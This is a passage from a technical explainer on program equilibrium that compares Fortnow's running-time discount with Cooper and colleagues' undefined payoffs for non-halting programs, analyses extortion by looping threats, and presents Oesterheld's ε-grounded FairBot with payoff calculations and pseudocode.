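In most of the games so far, the punishing program didn't need a simulation, because defecting or fighting hurts the opponent whatever the opponent does. But in the Largest Integer game, the punishing program has to find out what the deviating program will output. Two players each name an integer. The player with the larger integer gets 100 and the other gets 0, and a tie gives each 50.

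This game has no Nash equilibrium. However player 1 chooses a number, even at random, player 2 can name one large enough to win with a probability as close to 1 as they like. The game has no equilibrium in Tennenholtz's model either, because his programs give the same response to every text that differs from their own. A player can therefore always write a different text that names a larger number.

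Fortnow's programs output 1 if the other program has the agreed text. Otherwise they simulate the other program and output its number plus 1. When both players use the agreed program, each gets 50, less a small discount for comparing the texts. A player who deviates gets 0, either because the other program outputs a larger number or because neither program halts. For example, a program that also simulates its opponent and adds 1 will loop, since its opponent is doing the same.

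The result is very different when programs can't read each other. Fortnow and Santhanam look for equilibria of this version that remain stable as the discount for computing time shrinks. Each player tries to write a longer number than the other, until the discount reduces the prize to nothing. Every such equilibrium gives both players 0 in the limit, unless one of them has a much faster computer. In that case, there are equilibria in which that player wins.

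### The test programs under Fortnow's rule

Every match between the test programs and their opponents now has a payoff. The table gives the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma before the discount for running time, with the row player's first:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy | Loop | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Loop** | 0, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
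| **Threat** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Loop earns 0 against every opponent. Two copies of Identical are still in equilibrium, since a player who switches to Loop gets 0 instead of almost 3. A player does as well against an opponent that loops as against one that cooperates. For example, a program that always defects gets 4 in either case.

If both players submit Copy, neither program halts and each player earns 0. This isn't an equilibrium, because either player can switch to a program that always cooperates and halts at once. The other player's Copy then simulates that program and cooperates too, so both players get almost 3. The new pair isn't an equilibrium either, because the player still using Copy can switch to a program that defects and get 4.

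The problem remains if player 2 submits a program that cooperates only with the exact text of Copy and defects against everything else. Player 1 then has no reason to abandon Copy, but player 2 can earn slightly more by skipping the comparison and cooperating immediately, because Copy cooperates with any program that cooperates with it. Player 1 can then defect. Under Fortnow's rule, a check on the opponent survives in equilibrium only if the opponent would detect and punish its removal. Copy can't detect the removal because its behavior depends only on the other program's output.

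When Threat plays against a program that always cooperates, Threat's owner gets 4 and the cooperator's owner gets 0. The cooperator's owner does better by switching to a program that always defects. Threat simulates that program, finds that it plays D and loops forever. Because the defecting program has halted, its owner gets 4, the best payoff that defecting allows, and Threat's owner gets 0. The threat fails even though the program carries it out automatically, so that its owner can't back down.

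### Who should pay for a program that loops

Fortnow mentions several ways to vary the payoffs. When the opponent loops, a halting player could get the lowest payoff that their action allows instead of the highest. The discount could also depend on both running times, for instance as δ^(t_1 + t_2) or δ^max(t_1, t_2). One infinite running time would then make the discount factor 0, so whenever either program loops, both players would get 0, which is also the lowest payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

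The table compares what the victim gets against Threat under each rule, before any discount:

| When Threat loops and the victim's program halts | Victim cooperates | Victim defects |
|---|---|---|
| the victim gets the highest payoff their action allows | 0 | 4 |
| the victim gets the lowest payoff their action allows | 0 | 1 |
| everyone gets the worst payoff | 0 | 0 |

With the lowest payoff that defecting allows, the victim still gains 1 by resisting, so the threat fails again. If everyone gets the worst payoff when any program fails to halt, the victim gets 0 from any program and so gains nothing by resisting. Threat defects if the victim's program outputs C and loops if it outputs D. If the victim's program never halts, both programs loop.

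To turn this into an exact equilibrium, we have to change the victim's program, because if the victim always cooperates, the owner of Threat could defect without spending time on the simulation. Suppose instead that the victim submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is exactly that of Threat and defects otherwise. The owner of Threat then gets almost 4 and would get at most 1 with any other program, while the victim gets 0 with every program. Neither player can gain by switching, and the victim gets less than the minimax payoff of 1.

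The victim is indifferent in this example because a lone cooperator and a player whose program loops both get 0. If we add 1 to every payoff in the base game but leave the payoff for looping at 0, the victim gets 1 by cooperating with Threat and 0 by resisting, so resisting is strictly worse.

Fortnow says his results hold under all these variants, and his folk theorem does. Its proof never reaches a case in which one program halts and the other loops, so the payoff for that case doesn't matter. But the theorem only shows that certain payoffs can arise in equilibrium, and doesn't rule out others. Penalizing both players when one program loops adds equilibria like the one above, in which one player extorts the other.

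A threat to loop adds something new only if looping can hurt the other player more than any action in the base game. If the halting player gets the highest payoff their action allows, looping never hurts them more than an ordinary action, and if they get the lowest, it hurts them exactly as much as the opponent's most harmful action. Under either rule, a player can submit a program that immediately outputs their safest action and get at least w_i, apart from a tiny discount. Players lose this guarantee if one program's looping penalizes both players. To rule out such threats, the model has to penalize the owner of the looping program and leave the other player with at least the lowest payoff their action allows.

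With this protection, a referee cannot always determine both players' payoffs in practice. Suppose player 1's program has cooperated and player 2's program is still running after a very long time. A referee can safely stop it and give player 2 nothing, because the discount has already reduced player 2's payoff almost to 0. But player 1 should get 3 if player 2's program would never halt and 0 if it would eventually defect, and because of the halting problem no referee can always tell which. If the discount depended on both running times, the referee could stop the match and give both players 0 with almost no error, but Threat would then work.

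## Leaving the payoff undefined, and programs that loop as a threat

Cooper and colleagues assign no payoff when a program fails to halt. If any program never outputs an action, the match has no outcome, and a player looking for a better program considers only those that halt. This avoids having to choose a payoff for endless computation, but it also lets a player push an opponent below the minimax payoff by submitting the program Threat.

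### What counts as a best response

The programs in this model are deterministic, but their input includes an endless list of independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A set of programs halts almost surely if, with probability 1, every program in it outputs an action. A program that tosses a coin until it lands heads halts almost surely, because an endless run of tails has probability 0, but a program that loops forever one time in a thousand does not.

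If the programs (p_1, ..., p_n) halt almost surely against each other, player i's payoff is the expected value of u_i over the actions they output. If they don't, the outcome and everyone's payoffs are undefined. Program p_i is a best response to the other players' programs if player i cannot get a higher expected payoff with any other program that halts almost surely against them. In a program equilibrium, every program is a best response to the rest.

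Because looping has no payoff, adding a constant to every payoff in the base game changes nothing. Under Fortnow's rule, subtracting a constant could make looping attractive. The definition also works when programs use random numbers. Fortnow had to forbid them because a program that sometimes loops could otherwise earn more than his punishment is meant to allow. Under this definition, such a program has no payoff because the match sometimes never ends, so switching to it cannot upset an equilibrium.

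Two copies of Identical remain in equilibrium. A player who switches to Loop has an undefined payoff, and one who switches to any other program that halts earns at most 1 instead of 3. Loop cannot appear in any equilibrium, because it never halts, so every program's payoff against it is undefined and none is a best response.

The first section's table of the fifteen matches between the test programs and their opponents needs no additions under this rule. Three matches have payoffs and twelve are undefined, so only those three could be equilibria:

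- When Copy meets a program that always cooperates, Copy's owner could defect and get 4 instead of 3.
- When Copy meets a program that always defects, the defector's owner could cooperate and get 3 instead of 1.
- When Threat meets a program that always cooperates, neither owner can gain by switching.

The only equilibrium among the fifteen matches is therefore the one in which Threat's owner gets 4 and the cooperator's owner gets 0.

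### Threat against a cooperator

Suppose player 1 submits Threat and player 2 submits a program that always cooperates. Threat simulates player 2's program, gets C and outputs D. Player 1 cannot improve on this, since 4 is the highest payoff in the game. Running the simulation does not reduce player 1's payoff in this model, so player 1 has no reason to replace Threat with a program that always defects.

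Player 2 gets 0 and would like to defect. These are the options:

| Player 2 switches to a program that | Result against Threat | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates for certain, in any wording | Threat defects | 4, 0 |
| always defects | Threat loops | undefined |
| defects 1% of the time and otherwise cooperates | Threat loops 1% of the time | undefined |
| simulates Threat first, as Copy does | neither program halts | undefined |
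| never halts | Threat's simulation never ends | undefined |

Player 2 cannot write a program that cooperates in the simulation and defects in the real match, because it receives the same code and the same kind of random numbers in both. If it defects with any positive probability, Threat loops with that probability and the payoffs are undefined. Every program player 2 may consider therefore cooperates with probability 1 and earns 0. Always cooperating is a best response, and it forms a program equilibrium with Threat, even though player 2's minimax payoff is 1.

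In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains that one player cannot always cooperate while the other always defects in Tennenholtz's equilibria, because the cooperator would want to defect. Player 2 also wants to defect here, but the definition excludes that option from the comparison.

Leaving the payoff undefined is therefore not a neutral choice. Among programs that halt against each other, the definition picks out the same equilibria as a rule that gives every player minus infinity whenever there is any chance that some program won't halt. Player 2 accepts 0 because the definition treats every alternative as infinitely bad. (The two rules disagree only about programs that don't halt. Two copies of Loop would be in equilibrium under minus infinity, since neither player could escape it alone.)

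Programs that compare texts can exploit this even further:

```
Strict(opponent):
    if opponent's code = my code: output the agreed action
    else: repeat forever: do nothing
```

Suppose both players submit Strict in the game of fighting or relinquishing, with "relinquish" as the agreed action. Both get 0, and either would get 10 by fighting while the other relinquishes. But if a player changes even one character of the text, the other program loops. Strict therefore halts only against itself, which automatically makes it a best response, and both players are stuck below their minimax payoff of 2.

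If the text assigns each player an agreed strategy, as Tennenholtz's does, the same trick supports every feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, in every game.

### Halting that does not depend on the output

Cooper and colleagues show that the programs they design halt against each other and against a range of other programs, so they can use the definition as it stands. For results about simulating programs in general, they add a condition. Programs halt against each other output independently if

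1. they halt almost surely against each other, and
2. they still do so after we replace any one of them, p_i, with any program that halts almost surely on every input on which p_i does.

The replacement may output any action, as long as it halts wherever the original did. This excludes replacements such as Loop, which would prevent any match from ending. The condition therefore tests whether the other programs halt whatever action the replaced program takes.

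The pair of Threat and a program that always cooperates fails this test. We may replace the cooperating program with one that always defects, because both halt on every input, and Threat then loops.

| Pair | Replacement to try | Halts output independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and Identical | any program that always halts | yes, because the other Identical only compares texts |
| Copy and a program that always cooperates | any program that always halts, in place of the cooperator | yes, because Copy's simulation of it ends |
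| Threat and a program that always cooperates | a program that always defects, in place of the cooperator | no |
| Strict and Strict | a program that always defects, in place of either | no |

Copy is not an allowed replacement for the cooperator in the second row, because the cooperator halts when its input is Copy and Copy does not. Fortnow's agreed programs also pass the test. They simulate another program only when its text differs from the agreed text, and then they output an action. Any allowed replacement halts in that simulation, because the agreed program it replaces would have halted there.

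The condition restores individual rationality in two-player games. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, halt, and choose their outputs independently. Player i could switch to a program that ignores its input and plays a strategy that guarantees the minimax payoff v_i, which exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The new program halts on every input, so it is an allowed replacement and the opponent's program still halts. The switch therefore gives player i a defined payoff of at least v_i. Since the original program is a best response, its payoff must be at least as high. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 can always defect and get at least 1, so no equilibrium that meets the condition leaves player 2 with 0.

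Cooper and colleagues state this conclusion for any number of players, but with three or more their argument proves slightly less. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right, and players 2 and 3 each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 gets 0 if they choose left and both others choose 0, or if they choose right and both others choose 1. Otherwise player 1 gets 1. If players 2 and 3 randomise independently, the lowest payoff they can hold player 1 to is 3/4, which they do by each tossing a fair coin. This is player 1's minimax payoff.

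Suppose player 1 submits a program that picks left or right with equal probability. Players 2 and 3 can submit programs that both respond by choosing 0 every time, which leaves player 1 with 1/2. No fixed strategy guarantees player 1 more than this, so the argument only shows that player 1 gets at least 1/2 in equilibrium. In two-player games the two numbers are always equal.

### Programs that use their opponents only by running them

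The condition appears in a theorem about what Cooper and colleagues call simulationist programs. Roughly, a program is simulationist if it uses the other players' programs only by running them and looking at the output. Copy is simulationist, as is a program that always defects, since it doesn't use its opponent's program. Identical is not, because it reads its opponent's text.

The exact definition also restricts the inputs on which a program may run its opponent. Each input must be one of the programs in the match or another simulationist program. Without this restriction, a program could find out about its opponent's text indirectly. Consider this program:

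```
Inspector(opponent):
    if opponent's code = Copy's code: output C
    else: output D
```

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program with Inspector as its input. If player 2 submitted Copy, Copy runs Inspector on its own text, gets C and outputs C. If player 2 submitted Copy with one extra space, Inspector returns D and so does the modified Copy. Player 1's program can therefore detect the extra space without reading player 2's text directly. The definition forbids this because Inspector is not simulationist.

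The definition is recursive because it defines simulationist programs in terms of other simulationist programs, and its simplest cases are programs that don't use their opponents at all. Filan shows in the interview why something like this is hard to avoid. The seemingly natural requirement that a program treat two opponents alike whenever they always act alike would not cover Identical and a reworded version of it, because each cooperates only with its own exact copy. To count them as equivalent, we would have to leave opponents that read texts out of the comparison, and then we would need to say which opponents those are. Oesterheld replies that the recursive definition is partly an attempt to deal with such problems.

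Threat is simulationist because it only runs its opponent and looks at the output. Requiring programs to be simulationist therefore does not prevent extortion, and the theorem needs output-independent halting as a separate assumption.

The theorem limits the payoffs that simulationist programs can reach in equilibrium when they have no shared source of random numbers. In the proof, one player deviates to a program that runs the player's original program and counts how many levels deep its simulations go. The new program outputs what the original would if the count is small, and plays something else if the count is large. The other programs can react to this deviation only when their own simulations go at least one level deeper, so they sometimes don't react.

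A deviation can show that the original programs were not in equilibrium only if its payoff is defined. The new program halts on every input on which the original does, so under the condition the other programs halt too. Without the condition, the other programs could loop whenever they detected a deviation, which would leave its payoff undefined and exclude it from the comparison.

### Looping as a commitment

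Cooper and colleagues say they restrict programs to prevent them from strategically not halting, and call the constraint mild. They do not argue that submitting Threat would be a mistake. Under their definition, Threat earns 4 against a cooperator, as much as any program can earn, so the constraint removes this equilibrium by assumption.

One could object that program games are supposed to model commitment, and that a threat to loop is a commitment like any other. In the interview, Oesterheld describes punishment as doing something you wouldn't really want to do to give the other player an incentive. Tennenholtz's programs do this when they hold a deviating player to the minimax payoff, however much this lowers their own owner's payoff. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that a player can gain by limiting their own options, and adds that a commitment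 is valuable only if others believe it. Threat meets that requirement, because player 2 can read the code and player 1 cannot intervene once the match has started.

Threats to destroy value also appear outside program games. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) discusses a game between two cars at an intersection in which a signal recommends what each should do. Players can make the recommendations stable by credibly committing to destroy some value if anyone departs from them. This threat supports an arrangement that helps both cars. A threat to loop could do the same in the prisoner's dilemma, for example if two copies of Strict agree to cooperate. A ban on looping threats therefore removes some useful commitments as well as extortionate ones, though in the prisoner's dilemma Identical already supports cooperation without such a threat.

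Under this definition, Threat succeeds however little looping would hurt player 2, which is a problem. When a government walks out of trade talks, the other side can estimate what it would have without a deal and refuse the offer if that is better. Similarly, player 2 should give in to Threat only if a match that never ends is worth 0 or less to player 2, and should defect if it is worth 0.5. But the definition assigns no value to such a match, so player 2 gives in regardless. Fortnow's rule does assign a value, and under it player 2 refuses.

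Leaving the payoff undefined has odd effects when player 2 is unsure what player 1 has submitted. Suppose player 1 submits Identical with probability 99% and Threat with probability 1%, and we still require matches to halt almost surely. Player 2 would like to submit Identical too, since it gets 3 against itself. But Identical defects against Threat, which then loops, so the match has a 1% chance of never ending and the requirement rules Identical out. Player 2 has to submit a program that cooperates with Threat. Identical defects against any such program because its text is different, so player 2 gets at most 1 from Identical and 0 from Threat, an average of at most 0.99. For almost any finite payoff we assigned to the endless match, player 2 would do better by submitting Identical. Even a payoff of -100 would leave an average of 1.97.

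These effects suggest that we can learn little from the extortion equilibrium about how players would respond to a real threat, which is a good reason to exclude it. Looping threats might still work if we assigned payoffs to them. Neither the extortion equilibrium nor the condition that removes it specifies what each player gets when the threat is carried out.

That question is hard to avoid if players can misjudge each other. Player 1 might submit Threat, expecting player 2 to give in, while player 2 submits a program that always defects, expecting player 1 not to try. In the interview, Oesterheld compares a government's policy of not negotiating with terrorists to something in its source code, and a program that always defects is a similar policy. If both players commit in this way, the match never ends. The definition establishes only that this is not an equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements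 for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that work on program games has concentrated on Nash equilibria. It instead studies how players fail to coordinate on one, and allows them to have mistaken beliefs about each other's programs. Applying this approach to Threat against a program that always defects would require payoffs for the match. One simple choice, which Oesterheld mentions in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), is to treat a looping program as though it had played D, in which case player 2 would get 1 by refusing and Threat would fail.

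Players can still threaten to punish with ordinary actions, so a condition that excludes looping threats does not make every deal fair. The equilibrium in Tennenholtz's language that gives one player 1.5 and the other 3.5 meets the condition, because both programs always halt. The condition only ensures that the victim of a threat still gets what they could have secured by refusing.

As with Tennenholtz's requirement in a general language, a referee also couldn't enforce the condition by inspecting programs, because a test that worked for all programs would solve the halting problem. Instead, we have to prove that particular programs meet the condition. For programs that simulate each other, this means showing that the chain of simulations ends whatever actions the simulated programs output, for example because each program has some chance of acting without running the other.

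## The ε-grounded Fair Bot: simulating an opponent and still halting

Two copies of Copy never halt because each one always runs the other before it acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by adding a line that makes the program cooperate with probability ε without running its opponent. Two copies of this ε-grounded Fair Bot halt almost surely and cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program that halts.

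### The program

The ε-grounded Fair Bot uses a small probability ε, such as 0.05:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: output C and stop
    a = run(opponent, FairBot)
    output a
```

The last two lines are Copy. If ε is 0, the whole program is Copy, and if ε is 1, it always cooperates. Every run of the program, including a simulated one, makes its own random draw.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot plays only once, so it copies what the opponent does in a simulation.

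Jessica Taylor had earlier described essentially the same program, under the name NicerBot, in a forum comment that Oesterheld cites in a footnote. Instead of running its opponent, NicerBot gets the opponent's probability of cooperating from a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do. A forum comment from 2013 already contained a version that an ordinary computer can run.

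### Why two copies halt

Suppose both players submit FairBot. Player 1's program either stops at once or runs player 2's program, which either stops at once or runs player 1's program, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε and extends it with probability 1 − ε. The chain therefore has more than k runs with probability (1 − ε)^k. This approaches 0 as k grows, so an endless chain has probability 0 and the program halts almost surely.

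We can also prove this with an equation that shows why Copy fails. Let h be the probability that FairBot halts against FairBot. It halts if it stops at once, or if it runs the opponent and that run halts, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h.

When ε is greater than 0, the only solution is h = 1. For Copy, where ε is 0, the equation becomes h = h, which every value of h satisfies. The step-counting argument from the first section shows that h is 0 in that case.

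The average length of the chain is 1/ε runs. The first run always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − ε, the third with probability (1 − ε)², and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 the average is 20 runs, counting the real program. About half of all chains end within 14 runs, and about 0.6% have more than 100. Player 2's real program starts its own chain with separate random draws, so a whole match averages 40 runs.

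The two programs do not need the same ε, and one of them can be Copy. A match between Copy and FairBot still halts almost surely, but only every second run can end the chain, so at ε = 0.05 a chain that starts with Copy has 40 runs on average.

### Why two copies cooperate

Consider a chain of four runs:

1. Player 1's real program does not stop at once, so it runs player 2's program.
2. The simulated program of player 2 does not stop at once either, and runs player 1's program.
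3. That program runs player 2's program again.
4. This time the random draw comes up, and player 2's program outputs C.

The third run receives C and outputs C. The second run then does the same, followed by player 1's real program. A chain of any other length works the same way, because the last run always outputs C and every run above it copies the result. Player 2's chain usually has a different length, but it also ends in C. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1 and each get 3.

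The action in FairBot's first line decides this outcome. If the line were "with probability ε: output D", every chain would end in D and both players would defect. As the first section noted, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent when two programs copy each other, but Copy never reaches either outcome.

Random stopping also gives a definite result where no pair of actions is consistent. Let Reverse be a program that runs its opponent and outputs the other action. If FairBot cooperates against Reverse with probability q, then Reverse cooperates with probability 1 − q, so

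q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q), which gives q = 1/(2 − ε).

At ε = 0.05, FairBot cooperates about 51% of the time and Reverse about 49%. Both programs halt almost surely, since the chain of simulations ends as soon as FairBot halts without simulating Reverse.

### When switching pays

Suppose player 1 submits FairBot and player 2 considers a different program that halts almost surely against FairBot and cooperates with probability c. FairBot runs the same program on the same input, with fresh random numbers, so the simulated program also cooperates with probability c. FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c.

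In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. Player 2 therefore expects

3(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

A program that always defects (c = 0) gets 4 when FairBot stops at once, which happens with probability ε, and 1 the rest of the time. It earns 1 + 3ε on average, or 1.15 at ε = 0.05. A program that always cooperates against FairBot earns 3, as much as FairBot does.

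The payoffs of all other programs fall between these two, because the payoff changes at a constant rate as c rises. At ε = 0.05 the rate is 1.85, so a program that defects 1% of the time loses 0.0185. Switching to defection raises a player's payoff only if 2 − 3ε is negative, so ε must be greater than 2/3. At ε = 0.8, for example, a player who always defects gets 3.4, because FairBot so often cooperates without simulating its opponent. The condition is the same for both players. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) states it for two programs with different values of ε, which are in equilibrium if both values are at most 2/3 and at least one is greater than 0.

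Player 2 could also choose at random which program to submit. The expected payoff is then an average of those programs' payoffs, none of which exceeds 3.

In some other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, randomising can beat both pure choices. Suppose a lone defector gets 7 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same. If ε is close to 0, a program that always defects earns about 1 and one that always cooperates earns 3. A program that cooperates 5/6 of the time earns about 3.08, because it sometimes defects while FairBot, having simulated a cooperative run, cooperates. This cannot happen if twice the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the sum of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. The original payoffs meet this condition, since 6 is more than 4.

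The equilibrium does not depend on the exact text of the programs. If one player adds a space, rewords the code or picks a different ε, both still get 3. But a program that compares texts, such as Identical, still defects against FairBot because their texts differ, so FairBot nearly always defects too. At ε = 0.05, Identical's owner gets 1.15 and FairBot's owner gets 0.95.

### Repeated games and other strategies

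Oesterheld extends the method to other two-player games by turning strategies for a repeated game into programs for a game played once. Let π be a strategy that specifies an opening action and a response to each action the opponent might have taken in the last round. Either may be a mixed strategy. The corresponding program is called the ε-grounded π Bot:

```
GroundedPi(opponent):
    with probability ε: output π's opening action and stop
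    a = run(opponent, GroundedPi)
    output π's response to a
```

If π is tit for tat, this is FairBot.

This program corresponds to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε, so the lengths of the chain and of the repeated game have the same distribution. The last run in the chain, which acts without observing anything, corresponds to round 1, the run above it to round 2, and so on up to the real program, which corresponds to the final round. A run has no information about whether there are runs above it, or how many, just as a player in the repeated game does not know whether the current round is the last.

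A player who always defects against tit for tat in this repeated game gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The final round is the first round with probability ε, so the player's expected payoff in the final round is 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε, the same as it earns against FairBot.

FairBot also shares tit for tat's weaknesses. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes exploitability, which measures how much more an opponent can earn than the strategy's user. Tit for tat is slightly exploitable because it loses the first round to a constant defector, and FairBot is exploitable by the same amount. Against a program that always defects, FairBot's owner gets 1 − ε and the defector gets 1 + 3ε, a difference of 4ε.

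The correspondence is less exact when payoffs depend on the combination of the players' actions. Suppose both players get 1 if they choose the same letter, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Let π open with A and then always choose the letter that the opponent did not choose last time. In the repeated game, both players alternate between A and B, starting with A, so they always match. In the program game, however, the two programs' chains have independent lengths. Each program outputs A if its own chain has an odd number of runs and B if it has an even number, so they match only about half the time.

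This problem does not affect the prisoner's dilemma here, because each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on the other player's. Expected payoffs therefore depend only on the probability of each action, not on the combination. Cooper and colleagues call such payoffs additively separable. For a later version of the program whose random numbers are also independent between players, they find a simple relationship with repeated games when payoffs are additively separable, but not in general.

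#### What the opponent's last action leaves out

Responding to only one action limits the strategies a program can use. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, needs the whole history. Another strategy repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it also needs to know its own last action. A program could recover that action by running itself as well as its opponent, but each run would then start two more with probability 1 − ε. For small ε, runs would multiply faster than they stop. The same problem arises with several opponents.

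This restriction rules out some equilibria even between two players. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 has $3 and may keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 returns either $4 or $2. Suppose the players agree that player 1 always sends the money and player 2 returns $2 in 40% of cases and $4 otherwise. Player 1 then expects $3.20 instead of $3, and player 2 expects $2.80 instead of nothing. Tennenholtz's programs can support this agreement.

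The ε-grounded π Bot cannot enforce an agreement in which player 1 always sends the money and player 2 makes each of two choices about half the time. Player 1's program simulates only one choice by player 2, and because the agreement includes both choices, the program has to send the money whichever one comes up. Player 2 can then return $2 every time and earn $4. To detect the change, player 1's program would have to simulate several choices. The version that Cooper and colleagues develop does this, and it supports the agreement as an equilibrium.

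### Against Loop and Threat

FairBot can only be as reliable as its opponent. If the opponent halts against FairBot with probability h, FairBot halts with probability

ε + (1 − ε)h.

When h is 1, FairBot also halts almost surely. This is enough for the rule that leaves payoffs undefined when a program doesn't halt, since player 2 may only switch to programs that halt almost surely against FairBot, and the 2/3 bound covers all of these. It also means that two copies of FairBot halt output independently. Any allowed replacement for one copy must halt against every program that copy halts against, including FairBot, so the other copy's simulation ends whatever the replacement outputs.

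Loop has h = 0. FairBot halts with probability ε, when it cooperates without looking, and otherwise runs Loop and never finishes.

Threat never outputs C, so FairBot cooperates against it only when it stops at once, which happens with probability ε. Threat halts only when the FairBot it simulates cooperates, so its halting probability is h = ε. FairBot then halts with probability ε + (1 − ε)ε = 2ε − ε². At ε = 0.05, Threat halts 5% of the time and FairBot 9.75%.

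Under the rule that leaves payoffs undefined, neither match has a payoff. Fortnow's payoffs still make sense for programs that use random numbers, and they cover both matches. A program that loops gets 0, and a program that halts while its opponent loops gets the best payoff its action allows. The table shows the results for FairBot at ε = 0.05, ignoring the discount for running time.

| FairBot's opponent | FairBot halts | Opponent halts | FairBot's owner gets | Opponent's owner gets |
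|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Copy | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Loop | 5% | 0% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Threat | 9.75% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Player 2 has no reason to switch from FairBot to Loop or Threat. Switching to Loop lowers the player's payoff from 3 to 0. Switching to Threat yields at most 4, and only in the 5% of cases in which Threat halts, so the expected payoff is at most 0.2. More generally, it is at most 4ε, which is less than 3 for every ε up to 2/3.

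If Fortnow allowed random numbers, programs that loop only some of the time would upset some of his equilibria, but they gain no advantage against FairBot. Suppose we change such a program so that it cooperates whenever it would have looped. Where the real program would have looped, its owner got 0 and cannot do worse now. Where the simulated program would have looped, FairBot got stuck, and Fortnow's rule gave the owner the best payoff their action allows, which is the payoff against a cooperating opponent. FairBot now cooperates in that case, so the owner loses nothing. The changed program always halts and does at least as well as the original, and no program that always halts earns more than 3 against FairBot while ε is at most 2/3.

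However, FairBot's owner does badly in both matches, earning 0.15 against Loop and 0.33 against Threat, while an always-defecting program earns 4 against either under the same rule. This does not threaten the equilibrium, because an opponent who loops by mistake or out of spite also loses. But the owner of a program that simulates others has to accept the risk of meeting such an opponent.

### Cooperating with unconditional cooperators

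FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn 4. In the interview, Filan calls this "pretty sad", and Oesterheld replies that it is not so obvious how sad it is.

He imagines a player who chooses at random from a hierarchy of programs. The level 0 program always cooperates. Each higher-level program runs its opponent against the program one level below and cooperates if the opponent did. An opponent that defects against the level 0 program may be inside a simulation run by the level 1 program, which will then not cooperate with it.

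Suppose the player submits the program at level k of the hierarchy with probability ε(1 − ε)^k. A program that defects against level k gains 1 in a match with level k, but loses 3 in a match with level k + 1, which now defects. Level k + 1 is 1 − ε times as likely as level k, so defecting raises the expected payoff only if 1 > 3(1 − ε), which means ε > 2/3. This is the same threshold as for FairBot, where the program randomises instead of the player.

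Whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator therefore depends on who might have written it. Oesterheld contrasts a rock that has "cooperate" written on it with an opponent written by someone who knows the literature on program games. Nobody simulates what you do to the rock, so you lose nothing by defecting against it.

It is also hard to identify the programs that are safe to exploit. FairBot's owner would like to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if FairBot defected, but FairBot takes only one action against each opponent, so the question concerns something that never happens. In a repeated game, a player can test this by defecting in round 20, say, and watching the response. A programmer can add a line to FairBot that makes it defect against any program that never reads its opponent's code. Two copies of the amended program still cooperate, but Oesterheld regards such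 additions as tricks because they detect only particular kinds of unconditional cooperator.

### Running time

The main practical complaint about FairBot is that it takes longer as ε gets smaller. Filan calls this wasteful, because the programs call each other back and forth many times only to arrive at an outcome that was never in doubt. Oesterheld largely agrees. The obvious remedy is to choose a larger ε, and the equilibrium allows any value up to 2/3, at which a chain has only 1.5 runs on average. The cost is that defectors do better:

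| ε | Average runs per chain | Chains with more than 100 runs | Constant defector gets | FairBot's owner gets from a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically none | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Nobody defects in equilibrium, so the last two columns don't matter there. But a programmer who expects to meet some programs that always defect might accept 100 runs per chain to lose less to them.

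Oesterheld's own remedy is a clever compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the machine. The compiler could detect that the opponent is another ε-grounded program, draw the length of the chain at random, and work out the responses along it without carrying out all the calls. For two copies of FairBot, every chain ends in C and every response copies the previous one, so the compiler could replace the whole computation with "output C". It would need to detect only a few specific patterns, as ordinary compilers do, and would not have to prove things about programs in general. Filan suggests a simpler shortcut, in which the program first checks whether the opponent's text is identical to its own and cooperates if so, but this saves time only when the texts match.

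Running time can also grow much faster than the number of runs. If run is a built-in instruction, each additional run adds roughly the same amount of work. But suppose each program contains its own simulator, written in the same language, and each level of simulation doubles the time taken by the levels below it. A chain of n runs then takes about 2^n steps. At ε = 0.05, a chain with one more run is 0.95 times as likely but takes about twice as long, so the average time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

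Halting almost surely is therefore a weak guarantee if running time lowers payoffs at all. Under Fortnow's discount, two copies of FairBot are not exactly in equilibrium either because, as with Copy, a player can save time by switching to a program that always cooperates. But the gain is very small. With Fortnow's suggested δ of 1 − 10^−12, a chain that takes a million steps lowers its owner's payoff by about 0.000003.

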